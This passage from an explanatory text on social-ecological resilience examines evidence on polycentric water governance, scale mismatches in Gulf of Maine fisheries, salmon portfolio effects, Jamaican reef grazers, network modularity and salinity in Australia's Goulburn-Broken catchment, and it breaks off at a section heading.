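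In a follow-up study, Knieper and Pahl-Wostl used nearly the same data to ask what produces good water management. They scored management by the response to pollution incidents, the monitoring of water quality and weather, and knowledge of groundwater. Polycentric governance combined with high income and low corruption was sufficient for good management, with a consistency of 0.884, PRI consistency of 0.742 and coverage of 0.690. Even the shortest formula that passed included polycentricity, so wealth and low corruption were not enough alone. But only six basins clearly fit the combination, all in Europe or the United States: the Dutch part of the Rhine, the Thames, the Elbe, the Norrström in Sweden, the Upper Guadiana in Spain and the US part of the Rio Grande. These data therefore can't show what polycentric governance does for a poor country with a corrupt government. The Volga and three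 other basins had fairly good management without the combination.

Well-managed rivers were not reliably healthy. Of those six basins, only the Rhine, Thames and Elbe were in a rather good environmental state. All eight basins with little pressure from human use were poorly managed, but seven were in good condition, including the Okavango in Namibia and the Inner Niger Delta in Mali. Knieper and Pahl-Wostl suspect that societies set up water management in response to threats, much as villagers in India hired guards for forests already in bad condition. They recommend comparing how much rivers improve or deteriorate rather than what state they are in.

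### What 27 basins can show

The number of basins is small for this kind of analysis. Four yes-or-no conditions allow 16 combinations, which leaves fewer than two basins for each. The cases are also not all independent, since the follow-up counts the Brazilian and Uruguayan parts of one river, the Cuareim, as two. Researchers also have to decide which score counts as "more in than out", and Knieper and Pahl-Wostl admit that this step is somewhat arbitrary. With so few basins, moving one across that cutoff could change the result.

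A bigger worry, as with the commons, is that the same workshops supplied the information about both governance and performance. Experts who admired how their authorities cooperated may have scored the response to climate change generously as well. One of Twin2Go's results fits this suspicion. Access to drinking water, which was measured with international statistics, seemed to depend on general economic and institutional development, not on water governance. But the questionnaire also covered the state of the rivers, and well-governed basins didn't score higher there, so the experts' generosity probably can't explain all the results.

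The definition of polycentric governance is also part of the problem. Pahl-Wostl and Knieper call a basin polycentric only if its authorities coordinate effectively. Baldwin and colleagues note that scholars disagree on whether effective coordination is part of the definition or an outcome to test. If it is part of the definition, the claim that polycentric basins perform better is nearly circular, because only basins whose authorities already work well together would count as polycentric.

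The study is good evidence that distributed power and coordination went together with better responses to climate change, as experts judged them in 2010. It is a weak test of criterion validity because none of its scores is based on a drought or flood that struck after the experts filled in the questionnaire.

### The wider evidence

Baldwin and colleagues collected 179 empirical articles on polycentric governance published from 2006 to 2020 and analyzed 112 of them in depth. About half of the 112 examined performance. Many case studies reported more sustainable resource use or greater adaptive capacity, often provided that the decision-making centres could coordinate effectively. Others found polycentric governance ineffective or maladaptive, and several from the global South reported that reforms carried out in its name had undermined local users' authority.

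| Claimed feature | Studies with evidence for it |
|---|---|
| Room for experiments and learning | Nearly a dozen |
| Rules that fit local conditions | At least 3 |
| Long-term build-up of useful options | None |
| High costs of coordination | At least a dozen |
| Weak accountability | At least 8 |
| Exclusion of marginalized groups | At least 7 |
| Manipulation by powerful actors | At least 4 |

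The counts reflect what researchers looked for as much as what happens, and only 33 studies stated explicit hypotheses or propositions. At least five articles cautioned that decision-making centres do not automatically experiment. Baldwin and colleagues also suspect selection bias, because scholars choose cases that interest them. Baldwin's team wanted to explain why polycentric governance works in some places and fails in others, but the articles defined their variables too differently for a systematic comparison.

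Most of the studies covered two years or less. This is a serious gap, because the main argument for polycentric governance is that centres learn from each other and adjust, which may take decades. The few longer studies are not especially encouraging. Morrison found that governance of Australia's Great Barrier Reef had changed in small, unintended and maladaptive steps. Mostert found that change in historic water governance was difficult where several parties had an interest in keeping things as they were. Biddle and Baehler followed two water systems over several decades and concluded that political elites can reshape institutions for better or worse.

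Evidence on climate adaptation is even more limited. Biesbroek and Lesnikowski write in *Adaptation* that very few studies demonstrate the value of polycentric approaches for it. The exception they discuss is the 2012 comparison of river basins, which means that much of the case for polycentric adaptation comes from one set of workshops.

### Power between the centres

Three authorities with equal legal standing can have unequal influence. Morrison and colleagues distinguish three kinds of power that studies of polycentric governance tend to overlook. *Design* power is the power to write the rules, such as who sits on the river council. *Pragmatic* power is the power to carry out the rules, so a farming district that owns the pumps can agree to a pumping limit and then fail to enforce it. *Framing* power is influence over what people think the problem is. If the port convinces everyone that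 the river's problem is flooding, the council may never discuss the pumping.

REDD+ is an international program against deforestation that scholars generally regard as polycentric. In Indonesia, powerful organizations shaped its governance structures to suit their own interests. An expert who scored the number of participants and the coordination between them might still have rated the arrangement highly.

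Power also shifts over time. Morrison and colleagues class the Murray–Darling Basin as moderately polycentric but centralizing. All four states are still there, so a count of decision-making centres would miss the change. Kellner, Petrovics and Huitema (2024), in *Polycentric Climate Governance*, reviewed 28 empirical studies of efforts to cut emissions and found that only five dealt mainly with power. They also found that national governments were important, which counts against the common view that polycentric governance and state action are opposites.

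### Which features are worth measuring

Coordination has the most evidence behind it, because the basin comparisons and many of the case studies found benefits where it was present. An indicator should record whether one authority changed its plans after another objected and how long that took, which a list of committees would not show.

The evidence for shared rules is weaker if "rules" means legislation. *From applying panaceas to mastering complexity* found that legal frameworks had less influence on performance and that their influence depended more on context. A law requiring authorities to share data does little if they ignore it, so a researcher would need to check whether they share the data.

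Autonomy requires the money and staff to use legal powers. Biesbroek and Lesnikowski report a comparison of Finland, Italy and Sweden in which local climate action tended to lack money and staff where the central government did not mandate adaptation. Large cities could make up for this with their own resources more easily than small towns could. Municipalities that a map shows as legally independent may therefore have little capacity to adapt.

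In *Successful water governance pathways across problem contexts*, Bilalova, Jager and colleagues (2025) offer newer evidence for the same point. They applied the fuzzy-set method to 41 cases in which farms overused groundwater or surface water was polluted, and counted a case as successful if governance helped resolve the problem. Three combinations of features led to success, and all three included governance capacity, meaning the money, staff, skills and knowledge to carry out policies. No single feature guaranteed success, and the combination that worked depended on the type of problem.

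A basin may not have a single level of adaptive capacity. Villamayor-Tomas, cited by Baldwin and colleagues, studied polycentric governance where water and energy use depend on each other, and found that it adapted better to changes in water conditions than to changes in energy prices. A score for how well authorities coordinated during a drought may therefore be a poor guide to how they will handle a sharp rise in pumping costs.

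## The Gulf of Maine: when institutions and ecosystems differ in scale

Fisheries managers in the Gulf of Maine, the part of the Atlantic between Cape Cod and Nova Scotia, set catch limits for cod for decades without knowing where one population ended and the next began. They divided the cod in US waters into two large *stocks*, groups of fish that managers count and limit as single units. In *Atlantic Cod Stock Structure in the Gulf of Maine* (2004), the fisherman and researcher Ted Ames found a much finer division. He asked retired fishermen where they used to catch spawning cod, mapped the grounds along the coast, and found that cod no longer spawned on nearly half of them. In 2020 a working group of scientists concluded that the cod formed five biological populations, which did not match the two stocks.

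Lobster fishers in the same waters have more local control. Steneck, Hughes and colleagues (2011), in *Creation of a Gilded Trap by the High Economic Value*, describe how Maine divides its coast into seven zones. Each zone elects a representative, who reports its fishers' views to a statewide board, which meets with the state's managers. Above the state level, an interstate commission and the federal fisheries service manage lobster together.

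Cod was once Maine's most valuable catch and is now depleted, while lobster landings rose for about thirty years. Lobster income was already rising before the state created the zones in 1995, so they cannot be the whole explanation. Cod eat lobsters, so the failure of the cod fishery helped the lobster fishery. Steneck and colleagues attribute the boom to the loss of predators, limits that protect breeding lobsters and the fishers' own conservation ethic. *Understanding social resilience in the Maine lobster industry* adds favorable environmental conditions to these causes. Myers and Moore report that landings doubled from 2007 to 2013 although the number of traps fell by 10.5%, which suggests that the catch depended more on how many lobsters there were than on how hard people fished.

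### Three kinds of mismatch

Cumming, Cumming and Redman (2006), in *Scale Mismatches in Social-Ecological Systems*, proposed that resource management often fails because the managing institution and the ecological process operate at different scales. Later researchers commonly classify these mismatches as spatial, temporal or functional, and the Gulf has examples of each.

A *spatial* mismatch occurs when an institution and the ecological population it manages cover different areas, as when one catch limit applies to several local groups of cod. In *Matching Social and Ecological Systems in Complex Ocean Fisheries* (2006), James Wilson argued that managers usually treat a species at a single broad scale, although ocean ecosystems work at several. Managing at that scale makes it hard to notice what happens on a particular fishing ground and encourages fishing that wears down the local structure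 of the population. He recommended institutions at several scales, organized like the ecosystem and connected in a polycentric network.

A *temporal* mismatch is a difference in speed between an institution and the ecosystem it manages. Maine's sea urchin fishery began in 1987 to supply roe to Japan, and at first it was unregulated. Landings peaked six years later, when urchins brought in 15.6% of the state's fishing income, but by 2005 their share had fallen to 1.3%. Institutions can also change too quickly for the species they manage. SARAS Institute's *Scale mismatches* (2020) gives the example of elephants and oaks, which breed slowly and need policies that outlast a five- or six-year term of office.

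In a *functional* mismatch, the institution's task does not cover the process that causes the problem. Urchins had multiplied because fishing removed the cod that ate them, and when people fished out the urchins, the kelp forests grew back. Managing these species well would require considering them together, but the agencies manage individual fisheries.

Cumming and colleagues count a difference in scale as a mismatch only if it disrupts some function of the system, causes inefficiency or leads to the loss of an important component. This is sensible, since a national park can be larger than a pond inside it without causing any of these problems. But as with polycentric governance, the definition makes the claim that mismatches cause harm nearly circular unless researchers measure the difference in scale separately from the damage.

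### How a mismatch blocks correction

Suppose that a cod stock has three spawning groups, two in coastal bays and one on an offshore bank. The numbers are invented and in tonnes:

| Year | Bay A | Bay B | Offshore bank | Whole stock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 800 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 40 | 100 | 850 | 990 |
| 3 | 0 | 60 | 920 | 980 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 950 | 950 |

Managers who see only the last column learn that the stock has declined by 5%, which is probably within the error of their survey, even though two of the three groups have vanished. If cod return to spawn where they hatched, the offshore fish may not repopulate the bays for a long time.

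Something similar happened in Maine, where fishers learned in the 1930s to target coastal cod and haddock when the fish gathered to spawn. By 1949 the state's fisheries commissioner had declared the coastal populations depleted. But from the 1950s to the 1970s fishers made up for the loss by catching cod and other predatory fish farther offshore, so income from fishing gave little warning that the coastal populations were depleted.

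Even a clear signal can arrive too late. If a population halves at a steady pace, the share left when a new rule takes effect is:

share left = 0.5^(response time / halving time)

Suppose an institution needs six years to survey the fish, agree on a limit and enforce it. If the population halves every twelve years, 71% of it is left after six years, but if it halves every three years, only 25% is left. Whether the institution is slow therefore depends on the species.

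Lobster managers in southern New England were slow by this standard. Disease broke out in the unusually warm summer of 1998, and the number of lobsters in eastern Long Island Sound fell by more than 70%. In June 2010 managers declared that the region's stocks were failing to replace themselves and proposed closing the fishery for five years. Acting sooner might have left more adults to breed, but it would not have cooled the water, which was stressfully warm for lobsters in 11 of the 12 years from 1998 to 2009.

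The people who notice a problem may be unable to act on it. Lobster fishers sometimes find cod and other groundfish in their traps and usually release them. Steneck and colleagues point out that a record of the date, place and species could show where depleted stocks are recovering. But lobster zones do not set cod limits, and a fisher gains little by keeping such a record for another agency. Wilson, Acheson and Johnson (2013), whose study covers lobster, urchins and groundfish, assume that knowledge in a complex environment is valuable and hard to acquire. A fisher who has spent years locating fish has good reason to keep the location secret.

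### Measuring the fit

The simplest way to measure a mismatch in scale is to lay the institution's boundaries over those of the ecological process. If a spawning ground of 50 km² lies entirely inside a management area of 20,000 km², the managers cover 100% of the ground, but it makes up only 0.25% of their area, so losing it would hardly change their average figures. The first percentage matters more for fish that roam widely, because managers cannot protect them outside their borders, while the second matters more for cod with local spawning groups.

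Another method compares social networks with ecological ones. Guerrero, McAllister and colleagues (2013), in *Scale Mismatches, Conservation Planning, and the Value of Social-Network Analyses*, recommend studying social networks because ecological processes often cross governance boundaries. A researcher could link two bays if lobster larvae drift from one to the other, and link two fishing communities if they consult each other. If larvae connect six pairs of bays and the communities in three of those pairs consult, half of the ecological links have a matching social link. *Conservation success as a function of good alignment of social and ecological structures and processes* reports better conservation outcomes where the social and ecological sides were aligned. It also found that people contributed very unequally to the alignment, partly because they had different rights to use the resources.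 A single percentage would not show how much the alignment depended on a few people.

Researchers can also compare response time with the rate of change, as in the formula above. This comes closest to measuring the ability to correct a mistake, but response time is hard to establish. Someone has to judge which decision counts as the response and when the decline began, which is often clear only in retrospect.

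### What a study of 10,030 permissions found

Cumming and Dobbs (2020), in *Quantifying Social-Ecological Scale Mismatches Suggests People Should Be Managed at Broader Scales*, mapped 10,030 permissions that Australia's Great Barrier Reef marine park granted from 2007 to 2017 for activities such as tourism, research and pest removal. They then compared the size of the permitted areas with the size of the park's reefs, islands and other habitats.

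| What they mapped | Typical area |
|---|---|
| Reefs, islands and similar features | 0.41 km² |
| Non-reef habitats | 0.48 km² |
| Smaller permissions (72% of the total) | about 16 km² |
| Larger permissions (28% of the total) | about 99,000 km² |

Even the smaller permissions typically covered an area about 40 times as large as a reef feature. The division into two sizes is less certain. Cumming and Dobbs tested statistical models with two to five typical sizes and chose two, but in their published figures four sizes fit the data much better, even after allowing for the extra complexity. The permissions are larger than the ecological features either way.

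According to the study, the park is well managed by most accounts, even though this would be a bad result by the simplest idea of fit. One of the study's two authors works for the park authority, however, and Morrison judged the reef's governance much more harshly. Cumming and Dobbs suggest that broad rules can help people adapt. For example, a biologist looking for a certain sponge may get permission to sample several reefs, then stop once she finds it. If permission covered only one reef at a time, she would have to apply again whenever she found nothing.

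They acknowledge that the same freedom could allow overexploitation. A biologist needs a few cubic centimeters of sponge, but a cod fisher with access to a large area can empty one spawning ground and move on to the next. The difference in area could be the same in both cases, so this difference is a poor indicator unless researchers also know what people do with their freedom. The study had no data on where permit holders went, and it did not test whether a closer match in scale led to healthier reefs.

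Cumming and colleagues presented their claim as a hypothesis in 2006. In 2025, Ellis, Macpherson and colleagues wrote in *Scale and ecosystem-based management* that many problems in managing ecosystems "unsurprisingly" arise from mismatch. The claim is plausible, and the cod are a good example, but researchers seem to have accepted it faster than they have tested it. Cumming and Dobbs themselves noted that few studies had rigorously measured social and ecological scales together.

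### Lobster's gilded trap

Steneck and colleagues thought lobster's success was a danger. They called it a *gilded trap*, in which the profit from a resource leads people to overlook the growing risk of losing it. By about 2010, lobster made up over 80% of the value of Maine's catch, while soft-shell clams, in second place, made up 4.2%. The economic diversity of the state's fisheries, a measure of how evenly income is spread across species, had fallen by almost 70% over twenty years.

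Few people had a reason to complain, because inflation-adjusted income from lobster had risen by nearly 400% since 1985. Many fishers borrowed heavily because they and their bankers expected the catch to stay high. Canadian processors bought about 70% of Maine's lobsters. When the financial crisis hit in October 2008, the Icelandic banks that financed these processors became insolvent, and the processors shut down. The price of lobster fell to about $2 a pound while fuel and bait prices were at record highs. Some fishers had to sell property to make their loan payments.

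The crisis was short because demand returned and the catch kept growing. In 2009 the governor appointed a working group, which proposed using less bait and fewer traps and improving the marketing. The group did not mention the ecosystem or the risk of depending on one species. This is the functional mismatch again. Some people in Maine were responsible for the number of lobsters and others for their price, but Steneck and colleagues wondered who saw managing for diversity as their job.

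The islanders of Monhegan had reduced their dependence. They had exclusive fishing rights around the island, set few traps, fished only in winter when prices were usually high, and earned money from tourists in summer. This shows that a community can escape the trap, though perhaps only if it has similar rights and steady summer tourism.

According to the Maine Department of Marine Resources, lobster landings peaked at about 132 million pounds in 2016 and had fallen by about a third, to about 86 million, by 2024. High prices kept the 2024 catch worth about $528 million, roughly three-quarters of what the state's fishers earned. The sudden collapse that Steneck and colleagues feared had not happened by then, but the dependence on lobster they described had barely changed. The decline is serious because the coast has so little else to catch.

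### Is there a right scale?

When ecological processes overlap, no single boundary can fit them all. Two of the five cod populations share waters in the western Gulf but spawn at different times, so a line on a map cannot separate them. Lobster larvae often settle near their parents, which favors local management, but warming affects the whole Gulf. *“Generality of mis-fit”?*, an article on reindeer herding in northern Europe, argues that administrative and ecological scales may never match, and that researchers should pay more attention to managing the misfit.

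The usual reply is that organizations can link the scales instead of choosing one. Cumming and colleagues thought solutions usually require institutional changes at more than one level. Armitage (2009) likewise describes arrangements across several scales as a feature of adaptive co-management, in which users and governments share responsibility and revise their methods as they learn. Such an organization could tell a federal council that one bay has lost its cod, and explain a regional limit to the fishers in that bay. Maine's lobster fishery already has these links, from the zones up to the federal government. But information passes between levels only if someone is responsible for reporting it, and no one in that chain was responsible for reporting on economic diversity.

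Information that reaches the right level can still fail to change anything. In 2023 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, the interstate body for lobster, agreed to raise the minimum legal size if surveys showed a 35% decline in young lobsters. The surveys showed such a decline the same year. Many fishers disputed the need for the change and feared losing income. The commission postponed the increase, then repealed it in 2025 before it took effect. Whether or not the larger size was the right remedy, the commission had monitored at a suitable scale, received the warning in time and had the authority to act.

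## Bristol Bay salmon: diversity, redundancy and modularity

Schindler, Hilborn and Chasco's *The Benefits of a Diverse Portfolio and Threats to Future Returns* reports that Bristol Bay in Alaska has the largest group of sockeye salmon stocks in the world. The fishery depends on one species, as the Maine coast depends on lobster, but the bay's sockeye belong to several hundred separate populations. Adults return to spawn where they hatched, so each population adapts to its own stretch of water. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that sockeye in streams less than a mile apart show detectable genetic differences. Fish in small, cold streams spawn in late July and early August, while those in large rivers and lakes may spawn as late as October. These differences make the fishery less exposed, because a summer that ruins one stream can be ordinary for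 the rest.

Schindler, Hilborn and colleagues (2010), in *Population diversity and the portfolio effect in an exploited species*, calculated how much this variety steadies the fishery. They used five decades of data, including the salmon's numbers, ages and timing, according to Scientific American. The number of adults returning each year varied 2.2 times less than it would have if the bay held one uniform population. With a uniform population, managers would have had to close the fishery ten times as often.

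The second number is so much larger because closures happen only in very bad years. Suppose a fishery averages 30 million fish a year and closes when fewer than 19 million return. If returns follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 million, the fishery closes about once in 72 years. If the standard deviation is 11 million, 2.2 times as large, it closes about once in six years.

Nobody can observe Bristol Bay with a single uniform salmon stock, so both results depend on a calculation. Researchers usually compute the *coefficient of variation* (CV), the standard deviation divided by the mean, for each population. They use the average of these CVs as an estimate for a uniform stock and compare it with the CV of all the populations combined. They call the difference the *portfolio effect*, after the investor who spreads money over many investments.

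### Why correlation matters more than the count

Suppose there are n populations, each with variance s², and every pair has the correlation r. At r = 1 they rise and fall together, and at r = 0 they are unrelated. The variance of their sum has n terms for the populations themselves and n(n − 1) terms for the pairs, each worth r·s². Averaging divides the sum by n and its variance by n²:

variance of the average = (n·s² + n(n − 1)·r·s²) / n² = s² × (1/n + (1 − 1/n)r)

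The square root gives the standard deviation. For ten uncorrelated populations it is √0.1, or 32% of one population's. If r is 0.8, it is √(0.1 + 0.72), or 91%.

| Populations | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 | r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71% | 77% | 87% | 95% |
| 5 | 45% | 60% | 77% | 92% |
| 10 | 32% | 53% | 74% | 91% |
| 100 | 10% | 46% | 71% | 90% |

The average of two uncorrelated populations varies less than the average of a hundred populations with a correlation of 0.8 between them. If the correlation is r, the variance of the average can't fall below r times the variance of a single population, however many there are, because averaging doesn't remove the bad years they all share. A count of populations therefore means little unless someone also measures how closely they vary together.

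A reduction by a factor of 2.2 leaves about 45% of the original variability. If Bristol Bay's several hundred populations were all the same size and equally variable, this would imply an average correlation of about 0.2 between them, and together they would be about as steady as five uncorrelated populations.

Estuaries in the eastern Gulf of Mexico show the same problem with counting. *Population dynamics of Pinfish in the eastern Gulf of Mexico (1998-2016)* compares four of them and estimates that combining the two northern ones gives 35% more stability than a uniform population would have, while combining the two southern ones gives only 5% more.

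A portfolio also can't stop a decline that affects all its members. bioGraphic's *Trouble at Sea* reports that the weight of Bristol Bay sockeye has fallen by 10% since the early 1960s. Steady numbers of fish can hide such a trend.

### California's salmon fall into step

In 2008, managers closed the ocean fishery for California's Chinook salmon for the first time in its 157-year history. In *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex*, Carlson and Satterthwaite studied records from 1957 to 2008 for nine rivers that supply the fishery. Dams had cut the fish off from much of their spawning habitat, and hatcheries had made up for some of the loss. Fall-run fish from different rivers had become genetically indistinguishable, and over 90% of those caught in the ocean came from hatcheries.

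The total still varied less than the individual rivers did, but this proves little. As Doak and colleagues had pointed out in 1998, some steadying is statistically inevitable unless the parts move in perfect lockstep. Carlson and Satterthwaite therefore compared the reduction in CV with what equally large, unrelated rivers would achieve:

| Rivers combined | Actual reduction in CV | Ideal reduction |
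|---|---|---|
| 5 in the Sacramento basin | 38% | 55% |
| 4 in the San Joaquin basin | 27% | 50% |
| All 9 | 40% | 67% |

They also compared the first 25 years with the last 25. The average correlation between the Sacramento rivers rose from 0.23 to 0.39, and the reduction in CV shrank from 46% to 28%. For five equal rivers with these correlations, the formula gives a reduction that falls from 38% to 28%, which roughly matches the observed fall. Counting the rivers would have missed the change, because there were five throughout.

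It is less clear that the correlation could have served as a warning. The last 25 years include the collapse, and a collapse shared across rivers raises the correlation between them. A fair test would compute the correlation only from years before the collapse and check whether it predicted the closure.

Some evidence suggests that human interference makes salmon populations more alike. Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found that over 90% of Chinook populations in the heavily altered Snake River basin became more synchronized over forty years, while hatchery production increased. Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such general change. But the two regions differ in species and in much else besides hatcheries, so the comparison can't isolate the cause.

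How much a population steadies the total depends on its size as well as its correlation with the others. The San Joaquin's salmon numbers varied fairly independently of the Sacramento's, but there were only about a tenth as many fish, so adding them made the total just 2% steadier. The CV alone can also be misleading. A few well-chosen rivers had a lower CV than all of them together, although nobody would want to lose the others. Carlson and Satterthwaite recommend also tracking correlations, the evenness of the populations and the variety of ages and migration times.

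These measures still leave out the fishers. *Seasonal asynchrony and harvest diversification contribute to demersal finfish fisheries stability* reports that fish in Chesapeake Bay became more evenly distributed among species after the dominant species, mainly Atlantic croaker, declined. But the harvest became less stable, partly because people fished less once there was less to catch.

Sockeye returns in Canada's Skeena River are harder to explain by the portfolio effect. Price (2021) found that the diversity of the river's sockeye populations had declined by 70% over about a century, and that the number of returning wild fish was 69% lower. Yet total returns were no more variable than before, and enhancement of a single population had made up for the lost numbers. The stability could be because diversity matters less there than in Bristol Bay, or because the enhanced population has not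 yet had a really bad run of years.

### The last grazer on Jamaica's reefs

*Redundancy* means that several parts of a system can do the same job, so one can fill in for another. *Response diversity* means that those parts react differently to the same disturbance. *Toward Principles for Enhancing the Resilience of Ecosystem Services* (Biggs, Schlüter and colleagues, 2012) gives an example of the two working together. Mammals from mice to chimpanzees spread seeds in Ugandan forests, and when a local disturbance harms the small ones, the larger ones can continue because they move around more. If only mice spread the seeds, the forest would have redundancy but little response diversity, even with many kinds of mice.

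Jamaica's coral reefs lost both without looking damaged. Seaweed competes with coral for space, and grazing animals keep it short. *Catastrophes, Phase Shifts, and Large-Scale Degradation of a Caribbean Coral Reef* (Hughes, 1994) reports that trapping had reduced the weight of fish on the north coast by up to 80% by the late 1960s. The remaining seaweed-eating parrotfish and surgeonfish were small. But fishing had also removed the predators and competitors of a sea urchin, *Diadema antillarum*, which multiplied and took over the grazing. The reefs appeared healthy into the 1970s.

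In 1980 a hurricane smashed much of the shallow coral. Seaweed spread briefly, the grazers cleared it within months, and young corals began to settle. Then, in 1983, a disease that affected only this urchin species killed 99% of Jamaica's population. Seaweed spread again and stayed. Hughes compared surveys along more than 300 km of coast:

| | 1977–80 | 1990–93 |
|---|---|---|
| Coral cover | 52% | 3% |
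| Seaweed cover | 4% | 92% |

The surviving fish grazed more, but there were too few of them, and other urchin species did not increase to fill the gap. Another hurricane swept away much of the seaweed in 1988, but it grew back within weeks.

An annual survey of coral cover would have found nothing wrong before 1980. A list of grazing species would also have been reassuring, since the fish were still present. A better indicator is each species' share of the grazing. If an urchin does 90% of it and two kinds of fish do 5% each, dividing one by the sum of the squared shares gives 1 / (0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025), or about 1.2 effective grazers instead of three. Researchers would also have to estimate spare capacity, because this measure leaves out grazers that are idle now but could take over.

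Hughes had 17 years of annual monitoring, which is rare, but one island can't show how often lost redundancy ends this badly. *Coral-reef catastrophe*, an exchange between Hodgson, Ogden and Hughes, includes the objection that the monitoring left out at least one potentially important cause. Hughes had considered and rejected nutrient pollution as the cause of the seaweed bloom, because seaweed spread throughout the Caribbean right after the urchins died, usually far from any source of pollution. Seaweed declined and young corals increased where the urchins later came back on Jamaica's north coast, which also supports his account.

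### Containing damage in modules

The urchin disease spread through the species' entire range in about two years. *Modularity*, the extent to which a network consists of groups with many links inside them and few between them, could slow such a spread. A common measure is the share of links that lie inside groups, minus the share expected by chance. For example, six ponds might form two groups of three, with channels between all the ponds in each group and one channel connecting the groups. Six of the seven channels, or 86%, lie inside a group, compared with 50% expected by chance, so the modularity is 0.36. If every pond had a channel to every other, the modularity of the same groups would be −0.10.

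Ecologists have speculated since the 1970s that modular systems contain damage better, but they lacked experimental evidence (Sales-Pardo 2017, *The Importance of Being Modular*). *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact* (Gilarranz 2017) provided some, using springtails, tiny arthropods kept in networks of linked populations. The researchers wiped out one local population and measured how far the effects spread within and beyond its module. In highly modular networks, the damage stayed within the module.

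The team also analyzed a mathematical model of the system. Without disturbances, more modular networks supported fewer animals in total. But when even a small local disturbance occurred, modularity protected most of the other populations, which offset this loss. Whether modularity is worthwhile therefore depends on how often disturbances occur, which a modularity score doesn't measure.

Because the researchers caused the disturbance themselves, this is better evidence of cause and effect than the salmon records or the Jamaican surveys, but it covers only one kind of local damage in a small laboratory animal. FMRead's *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks* describes an outdoor experiment with seaweed. Researchers cleared patches in a network to let invasive turf algae spread, then surveyed it every summer from 2019 to 2023. Modularity limited the spread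 there too. Neither experiment tests a shock that hits every module at once, such as a warm ocean.

Links also help damaged places recover. Coral larvae from surviving patches can resettle a ruined reef only if currents carry them there. Biggs and colleagues conclude that resilience appears to be highest at moderate connectivity, but note that few empirical studies have tested this directly.

### Seven principles and what they cost

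Biggs and colleagues proposed seven principles for sustaining the benefits people get from ecosystems, such as fish and clean water. Three concern the system itself: maintain diversity and redundancy, manage connectivity (which includes modularity), and manage slow variables and feedbacks. The other four concern how people govern it: understand it as a complex adaptive system, encourage learning and experiments, broaden participation, and promote polycentric governance. Biggs, Schlüter and Schoon later expanded the list into a book, *Principles for Building Resilience*.

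The 2012 team reviewed the literature, debated candidate principles in a "mock court" and surveyed experts. This is a reasonable way to learn what specialists agree on, but it does not test whether places that follow the principles do better. Stockholm Resilience Centre's *A matter of principle* (2012) describes the list as preliminary. The review notes that researchers know less about social and economic diversity and redundancy than about the ecological kind. Evidence from salmon and urchins is therefore a weak basis for scoring government agencies.

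Redundancy costs money and makes coordination harder, as it does with overlapping river authorities. Going from five agencies to ten raises the number of pairs that may need to agree from 10 to 45. According to the review, redundancy in management organizations can also cause power struggles and contradictory regulations. Countries' differing interests and exposure to climate change have contributed to stalemate in climate negotiations, although the same differences might help some countries cope with a shock that overwhelms others.

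Biggs and colleagues therefore draw resilience as a hump-shaped curve, since a system with too little diversity or redundancy is brittle and one with too much stagnates. They acknowledge that nobody knows the curve's exact shape. An index that always gives more points for more diversity would raise some places' scores as they became harder to govern, and its builders could not tell which ones.

California's salmon managers face a similar trade-off. Hatcheries could raise the San Joaquin's low salmon numbers but may also make its fish more like those in other rivers. Restoring the rivers may take a long time, but Carlson and Satterthwaite favor it because varied habitats produce varied salmon.

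## The Goulburn-Broken catchment: adapting a system or replacing it

The Goulburn-Broken catchment is the land in the Australian state of Victoria that drains into the Goulburn and Broken rivers, and it is part of the Murray–Darling Basin. In the 2000s it had about 190,000 inhabitants, and its dairy farms, orchards and food factories helped it produce around a quarter of Victoria's export earnings. Its farmers have been fighting rising salty groundwater since the 1970s. In *Resilience, Adaptability, and Transformability in the Goulburn-Broken Catchment, Australia*, Walker, Abel and colleagues (2009) made what they believed was the first comprehensive assessment of a region's resilience. They concluded that the region had adapted to one problem after another but needed to transform.

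### How the salt rose

Before colonists arrived around 1830, deep-rooted trees and shrubs took up most of the rain that soaked into the ground. Farmers cleared about 85% of the woodland and forest in the middle of the catchment and 98% in the lower part. Crops and pasture have shallower roots, so more rain reached the groundwater. Irrigation added more water, partly because the government sold it below cost, so farmers had little reason to save it. As the groundwater rose, it dissolved salt stored in the soil.

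Serious damage begins when the water table rises to about two metres below the surface. From there, water moves up through the fine pores of the soil, evaporates and leaves its salt behind. Tree roots also work poorly in saturated soil, so the remaining trees take up less water and the water table rises further. Reversing the process therefore takes more trees than preventing it would have, an effect known as *hysteresis*.

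In 1973 and 1974, heavy rain raised the water table into this zone under more than a third of the irrigated region. Milk production fell, and orchards suffered badly. A model by John Anderies suggests that the rain only hastened the crisis, and that without the wet periods the water table would have reached the surface in 1984 instead of 1973.

Community leaders drew up a plan for the whole catchment, and farmers and governments shared the cost. They pumped out groundwater, dug drains and wasted less irrigation water. The federal and state governments created a council and a commission for the Murray–Darling in 1985, and regional catchment authorities followed in 1994. But pumping uses a lot of energy, and the region may send only a limited amount of salt down the Murray River, so some of the salty water has to go into evaporation ponds.

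### Adaptability and transformability

Pumping is a good example of *adaptability* because it moves the water table away from the dangerous depth while the land remains in farming. Walker and colleagues (2004) illustrated *transformability*, the capacity to replace the system, with southeastern Zimbabwe, where decades of cattle ranching had degraded the rangeland. After a severe drought in the early 1980s, ranchers removed their cattle and fences, merged many ranches into a few wildlife conservancies and made their living from tourism and hunting.

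Folke and colleagues (2010) use the Goulburn-Broken to warn that socially desirable adaptation may make a system vulnerable and lead it into a trap that is hard to leave. Their paper appears in the collection *Community Resilience to Climate Change*.

The 2009 assessment also distinguished two kinds of resilience. *Specified* resilience is the capacity of a particular part of a system to cope with a particular shock, such as dairy farms with rising salt. *General* resilience is the capacity to cope with shocks that nobody has identified. Improving specified resilience can weaken general resilience. After past droughts, for example, governments built more water storage, which made the region more dependent on irrigation and brought it closer to running short of water.

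For general resilience, Walker and colleagues looked at skills and social networks, learning, reserves, and variety in the landscape and economy. They thought the networks were fairly strong, but the region had few natural reserves, and its dairy cattle were so genetically similar that disease could spread easily. These were mostly judgements, and some were the catchment authority's ratings of itself. The authority rated its people, planning and knowledge as satisfactory, but its partnerships and the community's capacity as low.

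### Ten thresholds

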